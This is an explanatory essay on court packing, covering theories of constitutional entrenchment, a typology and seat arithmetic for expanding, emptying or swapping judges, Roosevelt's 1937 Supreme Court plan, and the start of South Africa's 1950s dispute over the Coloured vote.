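# Court packing and the capture of constitutional courts to override entrenched commitments

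## How changing the members of a body can change its commitments

Court packing means deliberately changing a court's membership so that its majority decides differently. Americans know it from President Franklin Roosevelt's failed 1937 plan to add justices to the US Supreme Court. Governments in Latin America, Europe, Africa and Asia have tried it too, often with more success. A government typically tries to pack a court that is blocking its plans when it lacks the votes to change the rule the court is applying. Any body that holds commitments of its own (what philosophers call a group agent), from a board of trustees to a trade union, can be packed in the same way, but most of the evidence comes from courts.

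### Constitutions, review and entrenchment

A constitution is the set of basic rules that establishes a government and limits its powers. It covers matters such as who makes the laws, how long a president serves, and which rights the state must not infringe. In most countries it is harder to change than an ordinary law. The US Congress passes a statute by simple majorities in both chambers, normally with the president's signature, but an amendment to the US Constitution needs two thirds of both chambers and then approval by three quarters of the states.

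A rule with this kind of protection is an entrenched commitment, which means the ordinary majority that makes other decisions cannot lawfully drop it. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, an article on why powerful people obey constitutions, adds that entrenchment is a matter of degree and is different from lasting a long time. Laws against murder have lasted for centuries because hardly anyone wants to repeal them, so their survival is not evidence of how well they would hold up against a majority that did.

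Constitutional review is the power of a court to declare a law invalid because it conflicts with the constitution. Some countries give this power to a special court that does little else. Others, such as the United States, leave it to a supreme court that also hears ordinary appeals. Both kinds count as constitutional courts.

The judges who exercise this power interpret text that other people wrote, often long ago and often in vague terms. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1868, guarantees everyone the "equal protection of the laws". In 1896 the Supreme Court held that a state could segregate railway carriages by race without violating that guarantee. In 1954, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, it held that states could not segregate public schools. The amendment's text had not changed between the two decisions, but none of the justices of 1896 was still on the Court.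 Levinson gives a longer list of changes that Americans made without amending the text: the huge growth of federal power, the rise of the administrative state, modern protections for free speech and privacy, and the constitutional law of gender equality.

Many people welcome some or all of those changes, so reinterpretation is not a defect in itself. But because judges can reinterpret the text, the amendment procedure protects only its wording. A party that could never win over two thirds of Congress and three quarters of the states may need only five justices, a majority of the Court, to change what the text means.

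### Why the guardians are not simply replaced

Writers on constitutions often cite the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast as they sailed past the Sirens so that he could not act on a temptation he foresaw. Levinson asks what serves as the ropes in a constitution. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that a sovereign who can make and repeal laws can free himself from any of them whenever he likes. James Madison, the main designer of the US Constitution, worried that written rights would be "parchment barriers", because the majority held real power and no outsider stood ready to enforce the rights against it.

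Lawyers usually say that courts enforce constitutional commitments. For Levinson, this leaves unexplained why people who control soldiers and budgets obey judges, who control neither. In Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, a reviewer of his article asks why Congress does not just abolish the Supreme Court.

Levinson finds the same structure in courts, central banks, independent agencies and treaties. The people in power want a policy to outlast them, so they hand decisions about it to another group. For this to work, the group must keep wanting to protect the policy, and the arrangement that gives the group its authority must survive after opponents of the policy take over. Levinson complains that social scientists have explained why the group would keep wanting to protect the policy much better than why the arrangement would survive. Court packers target the arrangement. They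 leave the court's powers and prestige in place but change the rules that decide who holds them, so that the judges no longer want to protect the policy.

A body's admission rule determines who counts as a member and who applies the rule. This rule may be easier to change than the commitments the members look after. The US Constitution does not fix the number of Supreme Court justices, so Congress sets it by ordinary statute. A right that takes a national supermajority to amend therefore depends on a court whose size Congress can change with simple majorities and the president's signature.

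American politicians have seldom done this, which is surprising if it is that easy. Levinson offers several explanations based on self-interest. Rivals benefit from having an accepted way to end a dispute. After the 2000 presidential election, both sides were better off with one president than with a continuing fight, even though the Supreme Court's ruling disappointed half the country. Parties that expect to alternate in office can treat an independent court as insurance for when they lose power. Lawyers and advocacy groups have spent years learning how to win in court and will defend the institution where those skills are useful. Politicians can also judge the court by all the decisions they expect from it in the future, so that one bad ruling does not outweigh the value of keeping it.

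The insurance argument implies that restraint should weaken when one party feels safe in power. Levinson suggests that attacks on the Court by the secure Republican majority after the Civil War, and by the secure Democratic majority of the 1930s, may fit this pattern. But a party about to lose power also has a motive to interfere with the courts. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, describe how the Federalists, after losing the election of 1800, used their last weeks in office to enlarge the federal judiciary and fill it with loyal judges for life. Thomas Jefferson, the incoming president, complained that his opponents had "retired into the judiciary as a stronghold". His party repealed the law that had enlarged the judiciary, began impeaching Federalist judges and, in Levinson's account, frightened the Supreme Court into docility. A party facing defeat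 wants an independent court, preferably one full of its friends, which gives the winners a reason not to respect the court's independence.

Josh Chafetz, in a response to Levinson, argues that interests cannot fully explain why people keep to a constitution. He argues that they also feel morally obliged to let the community's decisions govern them. This is hard to test in normal times, when a party has both self-interested and moral reasons to leave the court alone. The two explanations lead to different predictions when a party expects to rule for a long time. It then has much less self-interested reason to spare a hostile court, but a sense of duty would still restrain it. Levinson admits that the existing evidence settles very little about how much the public supports judicial independence.

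Levinson and Sachs treat control of judges as one of several ways to entrench a policy. Politicians can protect a policy formally, by making the rules for changing it stricter, or functionally, by arranging politics so that nobody with power will want to change it. One functional method is to change who belongs to the political community, for instance by admitting new states or naturalising immigrants. Levinson's earlier article mentions James Michael Curley, four times mayor of Boston, who on one account used inflammatory rhetoric and harsh redistribution to drive his wealthier opponents out of the city, leaving an electorate packed with voters who would re-elect him. Another method is to hand decisions to a body that one's allies control, such as a court or an agency. This works only if later governments find it difficult to take the decisions back, a condition that Levinson and Sachs call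 crucial and often overlooked.

### Expanding, emptying, swapping

A government that dislikes its constitutional court can wait for vacancies, ignore the rulings and lose some legitimacy, pressure the judges, remove whole subjects from the court's jurisdiction, or change who the judges are. Kosař and Šipulová (2023), in *Comparative court-packing*, gathered examples of this last option from around the world, nearly all from after the Second World War, and sorted them into three strategies.

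*Expanding* means adding seats. In 1990 President Carlos Menem of Argentina enlarged the Supreme Court from five judges to nine and filled the four new seats.

*Emptying* means removing sitting judges without replacing them. Brazil cut its Supreme Federal Tribunal from sixteen justices to eleven after a military government had enlarged it in 1965.

*Swapping* means replacing sitting judges without changing the size of the court. In 1977, an ordinance in Bangladesh lowered the judges' retirement age from 65 to 62, and several justices had to leave at once.

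Expanding is the most common of these, and Kosař and Šipulová suspect the reason is that it looks compatible with the rule of law, since every sitting judge stays. Emptying is harder to defend in public, because judges visibly lose their posts and the backlog of cases grows. Almost every government that cut the size of a court by statute was reacting to an earlier expansion. Argentina repeated this cycle for decades. Its court had seven judges in 1958, five after the 1966 coup, nine under Menem, and five again in 2006. A quieter way to empty a court is to leave vacancies unfilled. Czech President Václav Klaus declined to nominate new constitutional judges, which severely restricted the court's work between 2003 and 2005, though Kosař and Šipulová concede that not everyone would call this packing.

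Swapping covers the widest range of methods, from disciplinary charges and impeachment to bribes, forced resignations and, in a few countries, murder.

Packing a court can be more attractive than defying it, because a government that ignores a court has to keep doing so in public. Packing immediately gives the government a friendly majority and puts the court's authority behind it. The rules that secure judicial independence then protect the new judges from removal as well as they protected the earlier ones. A court is captured once its majority reliably serves the party that appointed it.

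### The arithmetic of seats

The number of seats needed to overturn a commitment depends on how the court is split and how it votes. Suppose a court of *n* members decides by simple majority, and *k* members defend the commitment while the other *n* − *k* would give it up.

If the government expands the body, it adds *x* opponents. The opponents win when *n* − *k* + *x* is greater than *k*, so the government has to add at least 2*k* − *n* + 1 of them.

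With emptying, the government removes *x* defenders. The *n* − *k* opponents win when they outnumber the *k* − *x* remaining defenders, so the smallest *x* that works is again 2*k* − *n* + 1.

When the government swaps members, each replacement moves a vote from one side to the other, which narrows the gap by two. The number of replacements it needs is (2*k* − *n*)/2, rounded down, plus 1.

If a nine-member court favours the commitment by 6 to 3, its opponents can gain a majority by expanding the court with four members who oppose the commitment (7 to 6), emptying it of four supporters without replacing them (3 to 2), or swapping two supporters for opponents (5 to 4).

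Sometimes the opponents need more than a bare majority to abandon a commitment. If they need two thirds of the vote, *n* − *k* + *x* has to reach two thirds of *n* + *x*, which requires *x* = 3*k* − *n* new members. On a body of nine that splits 5 to 4 in favor of the commitment, the opponents would need six new colleagues, giving them 10 votes out of 15. The table gives the number of new seats needed for a body of nine.

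| Defenders to opponents | Majority: expand | Majority: empty | Majority: swap | Two thirds: expand | Two thirds: empty | Two thirds: swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 to 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 to 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 to 1 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 15 | 8 | 5 |

A supermajority rule protects a court well against expansion but poorly against swapping. In the 5 to 4 court, the rule raises the number of seats a government has to create from two to six, but the number of judges it has to replace only from one to two. If the court is unanimous against the government, emptying cannot produce a friendly majority because there are no friendly judges. Emptying can still paralyse the court, which may be enough for a government that only wants its laws to escape review.

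The formulas can also be used to calculate the largest hostile majority that a given expansion could overcome. Menem's addition of four seats to a court of five was enough to overcome a 4 to 1 majority against him, but not a unanimous court. President Hugo Chávez of Venezuela enlarged his Supreme Court from twenty judges to thirty-two, which would have been enough to overcome a hostile majority of up to 15 to 5.

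Opponents of a commitment often need only enough judges to block a ruling against a law, not the majority assumed so far. If a law survives a tied vote, the government needs one seat fewer than the simple-majority formula for expanding gives. If the court needs a supermajority to strike down a law, the government needs fewer still. Kosař and Šipulová imagine a government with five friendly judges out of thirteen that adds two more. It still has only seven out of fifteen, but seven may be enough to block. Suppose the court needs three fifths of its members to annul a statute. The eight judges who defend the commitment could do so on a court of thirteen but not on a court of fifteen, and adding just one judge would have been enough to stop them. So although a supermajority requirement protects a commitment when it applies to the people who want to drop it, it weakens the commitment when it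 applies to the judges who enforce it.

The calculation assumes that the new members will vote as the government expects and that the existing members will not change their positions. The first assumption held for Menem's appointees, who sided with his government so reliably that Argentines called them the "automatic majority". But judges with secure tenure can disappoint the people who chose them, and sitting judges who are threatened may give in before any seat changes hands, or may resist more firmly. Only actual attempts can show how often either assumption fails.

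This account also assumes, for simplicity, that every judge sits on every case. Many courts work in panels, and a government that controls the relevant panel may not need to control the whole court. Chávez's expansion of the Venezuelan court gave him a majority on every panel, including the one for elections.

### Packing and ordinary appointment

On a court that divides 5 to 4, one retirement can shift the majority just as one swap can, so a shift in the majority is not enough to distinguish packing from the normal turnover of judges. In 2018 Justice Anthony Kennedy, who had often cast the deciding vote on the US Supreme Court, retired, and President Donald Trump moved the Court to the right by replacing him with the more conservative Brett Kavanaugh. Kosař and Šipulová do not count this as packing, because Kennedy left voluntarily and the Constitution lets the president choose a successor.

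Under their definition, a change of membership is packing if it affects an existing court, is brought about by someone involved in choosing judges, departs from existing constitutional norms, and creates a new majority or restricts the old one. The government's motive does not matter, so a law that lowers the retirement age for honest reasons still qualifies if it creates a new majority as a side effect. This definition is broader than the everyday meaning, which includes a purpose, and observers can apply it without having to determine ministers' motives. Although packing by definition departs from constitutional norms, they accept that it can sometimes be legitimate, for instance as a response to earlier packing.

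Whether politicians can gain a friendly majority by changing a court's membership often depends on how quickly the change takes effect. Britain introduced a retirement age of 75 for judges in 1959 but applied it only to new appointees, and the last judge with life tenure, Lord Denning, stayed until 1982, when he was 83. The European Union enlarged its General Court from 28 judges to 54 over several years, and the politicians behind the reform had left office by the time it was complete. Both changes were too slow for the British government or the EU to expect a friendly majority from them.

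The dispute is mostly about what counts as a constitutional norm. Kosař and Šipulová include unwritten conventions, and people disagree about which conventions exist. When Justice Antonin Scalia died in February 2016, the Republican majority in the Senate refused to consider President Barack Obama's nominee because an election was coming. When Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died in September 2020, a Republican Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett about a week before the election. Both vacancies arose by chance, but for Kosař and Šipulová, whether the Senate's conduct amounts to packing depends on whether there was a convention against confirming a justice in a presidential election year without support from both parties. Their text leaves this open, although their table of examples lists the United States in 2016 under thwarted selections.

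Levinson and Sachs raise a more basic difficulty, which is that ordinary appointments can also lock in a party's views. Presidents have always picked judges who would outlast them, and the Reagan administration, on one account, used appointments "to institutionalize the Reagan revolution". The best reason to object only to packing is probably that a party relying on vacancies cannot control when they come or how many there will be. It usually has to win several elections before it can remake a court, and that is some evidence of lasting public support. The evidence is noisy because vacancies come unevenly. Jimmy Carter served a full term without a Supreme Court vacancy, and Trump filled three in his first. Presidents have also created vacancies themselves. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson made Justice Arthur Goldberg ambassador to the United Nations and gave the seat to his friend Abe Fortas, which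 Kosař and Šipulová list as a case of packing.

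## Roosevelt's 1937 plan to enlarge the US Supreme Court

In February 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to let him add up to six justices to the nine-member Supreme Court. He had just won re-election in a landslide, his party held huge majorities in both chambers, and the Court had spent two years striking down parts of the New Deal, his programme for ending the Depression. Congress refused, but Roosevelt still got a friendly majority on the Court. Historians disagree about how much his threat contributed to this.

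### What the Court had struck down

The Court relied mainly on two doctrines, one of which limited the federal government. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce "among the several States", and the justices read this narrowly, excluding production and local trade unless they affected interstate commerce directly. In May 1935 the Court struck down a pension scheme for railway workers by 5 votes to 4. Later that month it unanimously struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act, under which the government had approved codes of wages, hours and prices for whole industries. The defendants ran a poultry slaughterhouse in Brooklyn, and the Court held that their wages and local sales affected interstate commerce only indirectly. It also held that Congress had given the president too much lawmaking power. In January 1936 the Court voted 6 to 3 against the Agricultural Adjustment Act,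 which paid farmers to grow less. The majority relied on the related ground that farm production was a matter for the states, and Congress could not use its power to tax and spend to control it.

The other doctrine, liberty of contract, limited the states as well. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take away anyone's life, liberty or property "without due process of law", and the Court took "liberty" to include the freedom of an employer and a worker to agree on any wage. In June 1936, in *Morehead v. Tipaldo*, the Court used this doctrine to strike down New York's minimum wage for women by five votes to four.

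Roosevelt's opponents thought he was exaggerating the damage the Court had done. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Reorganization of the Federal Judiciary* (1937), a report recommending that the Senate reject his plan, counted 2,699 laws that he had signed in his first term. The Court had annulled all or part of 11 of them, and three or more justices had dissented in only four cases. This count understates the damage because it gives the recovery and farm acts, which were central to the New Deal, the same weight as minor statutes.

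The Constitution's text does not mention liberty of contract or distinguish direct from indirect effects, and four justices dissented in the closest cases. Still, Congress could not override these doctrines by an ordinary vote while five justices held to them, so they worked like entrenched rules. Roosevelt held that the real commitment was the text, with its broad grants of power, and that the justices had replaced it with their own economic policy. His opponents held that the commitment was to let only the people change the limits on government, through the amendment procedure, and to have independent judges apply those limits in the meantime. The Constitution protects this independence by giving judges life tenure and forbidding Congress to cut their pay. But Congress sets the number of justices, so only convention barred Roosevelt's plan to add more.

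### The bill

*Message to Congress on the Reorganization of the Judicial Branch* (Roosevelt, 1937) included a draft bill covering every federal judge with life tenure. If a judge reached 70, had served at least ten years and did not resign or retire within six months, the president was to nominate an additional judge to the same court, subject to the Senate's consent. No seat would be added if the older judge left before the nomination. Each appointment would permanently enlarge the court, up to fifteen members for the Supreme Court and fifty new judges across the federal system.

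Six of the nine justices were over 70. Four of them, Willis Van Devanter, James McReynolds, George Sutherland and Pierce Butler, were the Court's reliable conservatives, whom journalists called the Four Horsemen. The other two were Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes and the liberal Louis Brandeis. The three younger justices were the liberals Harlan Stone and Benjamin Cardozo, and Owen Roberts, who shared the balance of power with Hughes.

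Under the formula for expanding a court, six new seats would have been enough to overcome a hostile majority of 7 to 2. Roberts had joined the Horsemen to make a 5 to 4 majority in *Tipaldo* and the railway pension case, which two new justices could have overturned. Hughes had joined them too in the farm case, and overturning that 6 to 3 majority would have taken four. Six new justices could not have upheld the National Industrial Recovery Act, because all nine sitting justices had voted against it.

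Under the bill, each of the six older justices could stay, which would add a seat to the Court, or retire and be replaced. Roosevelt would have gained a majority whichever they chose, as long as the new justices voted as he expected. If all six stayed, the Court would have had fifteen members, and the 6 to 3 majority against him would have become a 9 to 6 majority for him. If the Four Horsemen retired and Hughes and Brandeis stayed, it would have had eleven members, and Roosevelt's six appointees and the three liberals would have outvoted Hughes and Roberts 9 to 2. The worst outcome for him was for Brandeis alone to retire, which would still have given him a majority of 8 to 6.

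### Overwork and the fireside chat

Roosevelt presented the bill as a way to reduce delays in the courts. In his message of 5 February, he described crowded courts and elderly judges who had stopped inquiring into the present. He noted that 25 of the 237 life-tenured federal judges were over 70 and that the Supreme Court had declined to hear 717 of 867 petitions in the previous year. In a letter sent with the message, Attorney General Homer Cummings calculated that a district judge received an average of 484 new cases a year, not counting bankruptcies, compared with 276 in 1913.

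Others had already proposed adding a judge for each old one who did not retire. According to a Department of Justice statement (1937), the House of Representatives passed such a measure in 1869, but it failed in the Senate. Roosevelt noted in his message that successive attorneys general had recommended something similar for the lower courts every year from 1913 to 1916. The first, James McReynolds, was by 1937 one of the Four Horsemen on the Supreme Court.

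But the bill did not fit its stated purpose. The Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that the number of new judges would depend on how many older judges refused to leave, not on how many cases were waiting. By June there were 24 federal judges aged 70 or over, and only 10 of them sat in the district courts, where trials took place. The president could appoint a man of 69 with no judicial experience, and the law would not affect him until he was nearly 80. Once the Supreme Court reached fifteen members, the bill would provide no more "new blood", and all fifteen could grow old together. A court that needed more judges would get no additional ones if its older judges retired. Cummings told the committee that if the justices thought six additional colleagues would harm the Court, they could prevent the appointments by resigning.

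Roosevelt was more candid in *Fireside Chat 9* (1937), a radio address he gave on 9 March. He still promised quicker justice, but he spent most of the address on the Court's rulings. He quoted dissents by Hughes and Stone to argue that the Constitution had not compelled the majority's decisions, and said the country had to "save the Constitution from the Court and the Court from itself". He denied wanting "spineless puppets" who would decide particular cases as he wished, but said that if packing the Court meant appointing justices who would not override Congress on questions of policy, he was in favour of it.

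Roosevelt also explained that he had not proposed an amendment because his supporters could not agree on a text. Even if two thirds of both chambers accepted one, thirteen states with 5 per cent of the voting population could block it. If it was ratified, its meaning would still depend on the justices. This last point is hard to answer, because a court that reads existing grants of power narrowly can read a new one narrowly too.

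If rights mean what the justices say, then whoever can add justices at will controls the rights, and the committee saw that this also counted against Roosevelt's own plan. It warned workers who wanted a Court that would uphold minimum wages that another administration could use the same procedure to lengthen hours and cut pay. It gave the same warning about freedom of speech and the rest of the Bill of Rights. The committee granted, for the sake of argument, that the Court had been badly wrong. Its remedies were impeachment for real misconduct and, for old age, a constitutional amendment setting fixed terms or a retirement age. These were slow and difficult, but in the committee's view the people had chosen to make them so.

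### The defeat

Roosevelt's plan never had a clear majority of the public behind it. About a month after the announcement, Gallup found 47 per cent in favour and 53 per cent against. Seventy per cent of Democrats supported it, while 92 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of a special sample of lawyers opposed it. Pollsters in the 1930s used quotas rather than random samples, so the six-point gap is weak evidence of majority opposition. Even so, opinion stayed closely divided for months, a poor result for a president who had just won a landslide.

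Blake (2019), in *Justice Under the Constitution, Not Over It*, found that the public opposed the Court's decisions against the New Deal but that most Americans also opposed packing the Court in response. *Mr. Dooley and Mr. Gallup*, which covers the Gallup and Roper polls published between 1935 and 1940 on five areas of policy, offers a possible reason. The voters in these polls were more moderate than Roosevelt's election victory suggests, and the Court needed to change its doctrine comparatively little to give them what they wanted.

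The Court then began to uphold economic and social legislation. On 29 March 1937, in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*, it upheld Washington State's minimum wage for women by 5 votes to 4, with Roberts in the majority. In April it upheld the National Labor Relations Act, which protected trade unions, and in May it upheld the new social security system.

Caldeira (1987), in *Public Opinion and the U.S. Supreme Court*, used 18 national Gallup surveys taken between 3 February and 10 June to study how such events affected public attitudes to the plan. He concluded that the justices' actions and mass media coverage had a crucial influence. If he is right, the justices helped to defeat the plan by their rulings. But a presidential broadcast, a chief justice's letter to the Senate and several major judgments came within weeks of each other, so it is difficult to tell from 18 surveys how much any one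 event mattered.

On 18 May Van Devanter announced that he would retire on 2 June. Congress had recently made this easier by giving justices the same retirement terms as other federal judges, a measure Roosevelt had endorsed in his February message. Van Devanter's departure was enough to reverse the *Tipaldo* majority even if Roberts went back to his old position. It also left five justices over 70, so the bill could now enlarge the Court to fourteen at most, and the committee observed that a Court of that size might divide 7 to 7.

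The committee published its report on 14 June. Seven of the ten senators who signed it were Democrats. The ten called the bill a measure that "should be so emphatically rejected that its parallel will never again be presented". One of the Democrats, Carl Hatch of New Mexico, added a milder statement. He thought suitable amendments could turn the bill into a permanent plan for bringing in new judges gradually, with safeguards against its use to control decisions.

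The Senate majority leader, Joseph Robinson, proposed a compromise. The New Zealand newspaper *Manawatu Standard* reported in *Court Reform* (1937) that his bill would let the president appoint four extra justices, one a year, to match those who had reached 75. At that pace, Roosevelt would have had to wait until his last year in office for the fourth seat if he had served only two terms. Robinson's colleagues had promised support out of personal loyalty to him, and many of them felt free to change sides when he died on 14 July. Eight days later the Senate killed the bill by sending it back to committee. In August Congress passed a modest law on court procedure that created no new seats.

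### Did the threat change Justice Roberts's votes?

In the judgment of March 1937, seven weeks after Roosevelt announced his plan, Roberts voted for a minimum wage for women after voting against one in June 1936. Americans soon joked about "the switch in time that saved nine". On this account, Roberts changed his vote to save the Court from packing, and Roosevelt got what he wanted without adding any justices.

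The announcement of Roosevelt's plan on 5 February 1937 does not explain Roberts's vote in *Parrish*, because he had already taken the liberal side when the justices voted in private on 19 December 1936. That vote was 4 to 4 because Stone was ill, and his colleagues expected him to break the tie in favour of the law. Ho and Quinn (2010), in *Did a Switch in Time Save Nine?*, note that after the announcement the justices held back the judgment until the end of March so that they would not seem to be giving in.

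The legal historian Barry Cushman and others who explain the change through legal doctrine doubt that there was a sudden switch. In 1934 Roberts had written the opinion in *Nebbia v. New York*, which let a state fix the price of milk, and Cushman considers that case the turning point. The later New Deal laws were also better drafted, and the government had better lawyers. Roberts's own explanation was that New York had not asked the Court in *Tipaldo* to overrule its 1923 precedent against minimum wages. Felix Frankfurter, who as a law professor in 1937 had found the two votes impossible to reconcile, defended Roberts's consistency after joining the Court. Cushman adds that the plan met fierce resistance from the start, so the justices had less reason to fear it than people commonly assume.

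Other historians point to political events before February 1937. Roosevelt had won reelection in a landslide in November 1936, and members of Congress were already proposing ways to curb the Court. Roberts could have reacted to those events without knowing about the plan.

Ho and Quinn set out to settle only whether an abrupt change took place. They collected every divided decision from February 1932 to June 1941, which came to 334 cases and 2,813 votes. Their statistical model gives each justice a position *θ* on a line running from liberal to conservative, and estimates the positions from how often the justices voted together. In simplified form, the probability that a justice sides with the majority in a given case is

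Φ(*a* + *bθ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The value of *a* reflects how many justices dissented in that case, and *b* reflects how closely the votes followed the liberal–conservative line. A case that split the Court along unusual lines has a *b* near zero, and so has almost no influence on the estimated positions.

The raw votes already show a break. The table gives the share of divided cases in which Roberts sided with all three liberals or with all four Horsemen. Supreme Court terms start in October, so the 1936 term includes *Parrish*.

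| Term | Divided cases | With all three liberals | With all four Horsemen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 (from February 1932) | 12 | 75% | 25% |
| 1932 | 29 | 48% | 41% |
| 1933 | 27 | 37% | 52% |
| 1934 | 22 | 23% | 64% |
| 1935 | 28 | 18% | 68% |
| 1936 | 33 | 73% | 18% |

These figures fit poorly with a gradual move to the left. Roberts drifted towards the Horsemen for four years and then abruptly reversed. When Ho and Quinn modelled his positions before and after *Parrish* separately, the estimated probability that he had not moved left was practically zero, though only 21 divided cases came after the break. They also tested 61 cases from the preceding three years as possible turning points and found the sharpest change near the beginning of the 1936 term, soon after the election and before the Court issued *Parrish*. When they removed that term's cases, they found no leftward move.

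One objection is that Roberts may have voted differently because the cases changed, rather than because his views did. The model allows for differences between cases, and the result held when Ho and Quinn dropped the twelve cases of the 1936 term that none of five leading studies had cited. But if a run of cases happened to appeal only to the justice in the middle, the votes would look much the same as if he had changed his mind. Ho and Quinn accept that government lawyers may have learned how to win Roberts over, but they ask why, if so, he seems to have moved back to the right within a few years. That move back is less certain than the original shift, because so many new justices arrived after 1937 that few of his earlier colleagues remained to compare him with.

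The most plausible reading is that Roberts did change abruptly, and that the plan did not cause his December vote in *Parrish* but the election may have. The Court heard the labour cases in February, just after Roosevelt announced the plan, so the threat may have strengthened a change that had already begun. Ho and Quinn leave the question of motive open.

### The majority that came through vacancies

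Roberts's motives soon stopped mattering because Roosevelt, who had not filled a single seat on the Court in his first four years, began to make appointments. In August 1937 he replaced Van Devanter with Hugo Black, a senator who had supported the plan, and in January 1938 he replaced Sutherland with Stanley Reed, the lawyer who had been defending the New Deal before the Court. Less than a year after Roosevelt had asked for six extra seats, the old 6 to 3 majority would have been outvoted 5 to 4 even if Hughes and Roberts had rejoined the conservatives.

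Cardozo, Brandeis and Butler left the Court by the end of 1939, and by his death in 1945 Roosevelt had appointed eight justices. Ho and Quinn attribute the Court's long-term transformation overwhelmingly to these appointments. They estimate that Roberts, who had been at the centre of the old Court, was the most conservative justice within three terms, to the right of even McReynolds.

The Senate committee had advised the country to wait for "orderly but inevitable change of personnel", and that change came sooner than anyone could have counted on. But Roosevelt could not have known this in February 1937. His opponents on the bench had life tenure and good reason to stay until he left office, which seemed likely to happen in 1941.

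### Earlier changes in the size of the Court

Roosevelt argued that Congress had changed the number of justices many times before. The Senate Judiciary Committee reviewed the same history and concluded that his bill had no precedent.

| Year | Change in seats | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1801 | 6 to 5 | The outgoing Federalists provided that the next vacancy should stay unfilled |
| 1802 | 5 to 6 | Jefferson's party repealed the cut |
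| 1807 | 6 to 7 | Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee needed a new judicial circuit |
| 1837 | 7 to 9 | New western states needed more circuits |
| 1863 | 9 to 10 | The Pacific coast received its own circuit |
| 1866 | 10 to 7 | Congress stopped President Andrew Johnson from filling vacancies |
| 1869 | to 9 | Congress restored appointments once Ulysses Grant was president |

Most of the increases can be explained by the justices' duty to hear cases in regional circuits, which required more justices as the country grew. But the committee was writing to defeat a bill, and it judged earlier Congresses' motives charitably. Jefferson's supporters said that the 1801 cut was meant to deny him an appointment. The tenth seat, added in 1863, may have met a need in California, but it also gave Lincoln a fourth appointee during the Civil War. The committee conceded that Congress acted in 1866 to keep Johnson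 from influencing the Court, but argued that reducing the Court to block a president is hardly a precedent for enlarging it to help one. In Kosař and Šipulová's terms, the 1866 reduction was an attempt at emptying. The record contains no clear case of Congress adding seats to reverse the Court's decisions.

The nearest candidate is the reversal in the Legal Tender Cases. During the Civil War, Congress had made paper money valid for paying debts. On 7 February 1870, in *Hepburn v. Griswold*, the Court held by 4 votes to 3 that this was unconstitutional for debts contracted before the law. The same day, Grant nominated William Strong and Joseph Bradley to two vacant seats. Both of their votes were needed in May 1871, when they joined the three dissenters to overrule the decision by 5 to 4.

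The Senate Judiciary Committee cleared both Congress and Grant of packing. Congress had fixed the number of justices at nine in April 1869, ten months before the decision, and had created only one of the two vacancies. The other arose when Justice Robert Grier resigned. Grant had first nominated Ebenezer Hoar, whom the Senate rejected, and Edwin Stanton, who died four days after his confirmation. These facts defend Congress better than they defend Grant, who knew that the question was before the Court and could choose nominees whose views were known. Strong had already upheld the law as a state judge in Pennsylvania. But filling existing vacancies in this way is ordinary appointment. The episode shows how easily a constitutional ruling could be reversed once two seats happened to be vacant.

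### Enlargement after Roosevelt

The Supreme Court has had nine seats since 1869. The idea of adding more returned after the Senate disputes of 2016 and 2020, which left a 6 to 3 conservative majority. In 2021 a group of Democrats in Congress introduced a bill to expand the Court to thirteen seats, just enough to overturn that majority, but it never reached a vote.

*Public Response to Proposals to Reform the Supreme Court*, a survey analysis written after Ruth Bader Ginsburg's death in 2020, found that support for enlarging the Court was about 20 percentage points lower than support for Roosevelt's 1937 plan had been. About 60 per cent of Americans preferred to replace life tenure with fixed terms, more than twice the share who wanted a larger bench. Fixed terms are harder to enact, however, because ending life tenure may require a constitutional amendment.

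States have enlarged their own supreme courts more recently. In 2016 Arizona went from five justices to seven, and Georgia passed a law to go from seven to nine. Supporters in Arizona, like Roosevelt in his February message, argued that more judges could handle more cases, but the state's chief justice replied that the court's workload did not require them. Two extra seats can overturn a 3 to 2 majority, but Republican governors had already appointed four of Arizona's five justices, so the new seats enlarged an existing friendly majority. This makes Arizona a doubtful case of packing under Kosař and Šipulová's definition.

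## South Africa, 1951–1957: removing an entrenched voting right

Roosevelt and his critics disagreed about what the US Constitution committed the country to, but South Africa's constitution stated both the commitment at issue in the 1950s and the majority needed to end it. The South Africa Act 1909, the British statute that served as the country's constitution, protected the right of Coloured men in the Cape Province to vote on the same electoral roll as whites. (Coloured was the official term for people classed as neither white, African nor Asian, most of them of mixed descent.) Parliament could end that right only with the votes of two thirds of all the members of its two houses. The National Party government first tried to end it without a two-thirds majority, then tried and failed to get one. In 1955 it secured the votes by changing the membership of the Senate, the upper house, and it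 enlarged the highest court in the same year.

### The entrenched clauses

Before South Africa became a single state in 1910, men of any race could vote in the Cape Colony if they met property and literacy qualifications, while only white men could vote in the Transvaal and the Orange River Colony. According to *Der Verfassungsstreit in der Südafrikanischen Union um das Wahlgesetz von 1951* (1953), a German account of the dispute, the colonies could agree to unite only by guaranteeing the existing Cape franchise and equal status for the two white groups' languages.

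Section 35 of the Act therefore forbade any law that disqualified a Cape voter "by reason of his race or colour only", unless both houses sat together to pass it and two thirds of their total membership supported it at the final reading. An absent member thus had the same effect as a vote against. Section 152 allowed Parliament to amend most of the Act by ordinary law, but it required the same two thirds to change section 35, the language clause or section 152 itself. If section 152 had not protected itself, a government could have repealed the two-thirds rule by a simple majority and then abolished the voting right the same way.

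The clause did not protect voters against a broad majority. In 1936 the two houses used the special procedure to move African voters in the Cape to a separate roll. *Hertzog's Native Bill Passed* (1936), in the newspaper *Umsebenzi*, reported the vote as 169 to 11. Parliament had already weakened the Coloured vote without removing anyone from the roll. It gave the vote to white women in 1930 and to all adult white men in 1931, while Coloured men still had to meet the old qualifications. The pseudonymous Ausi, in *The Story of the Coloured Vote, and the Myth of "Cape Liberalism"*, wrote that by 1956 the Coloured vote was little more than a token.

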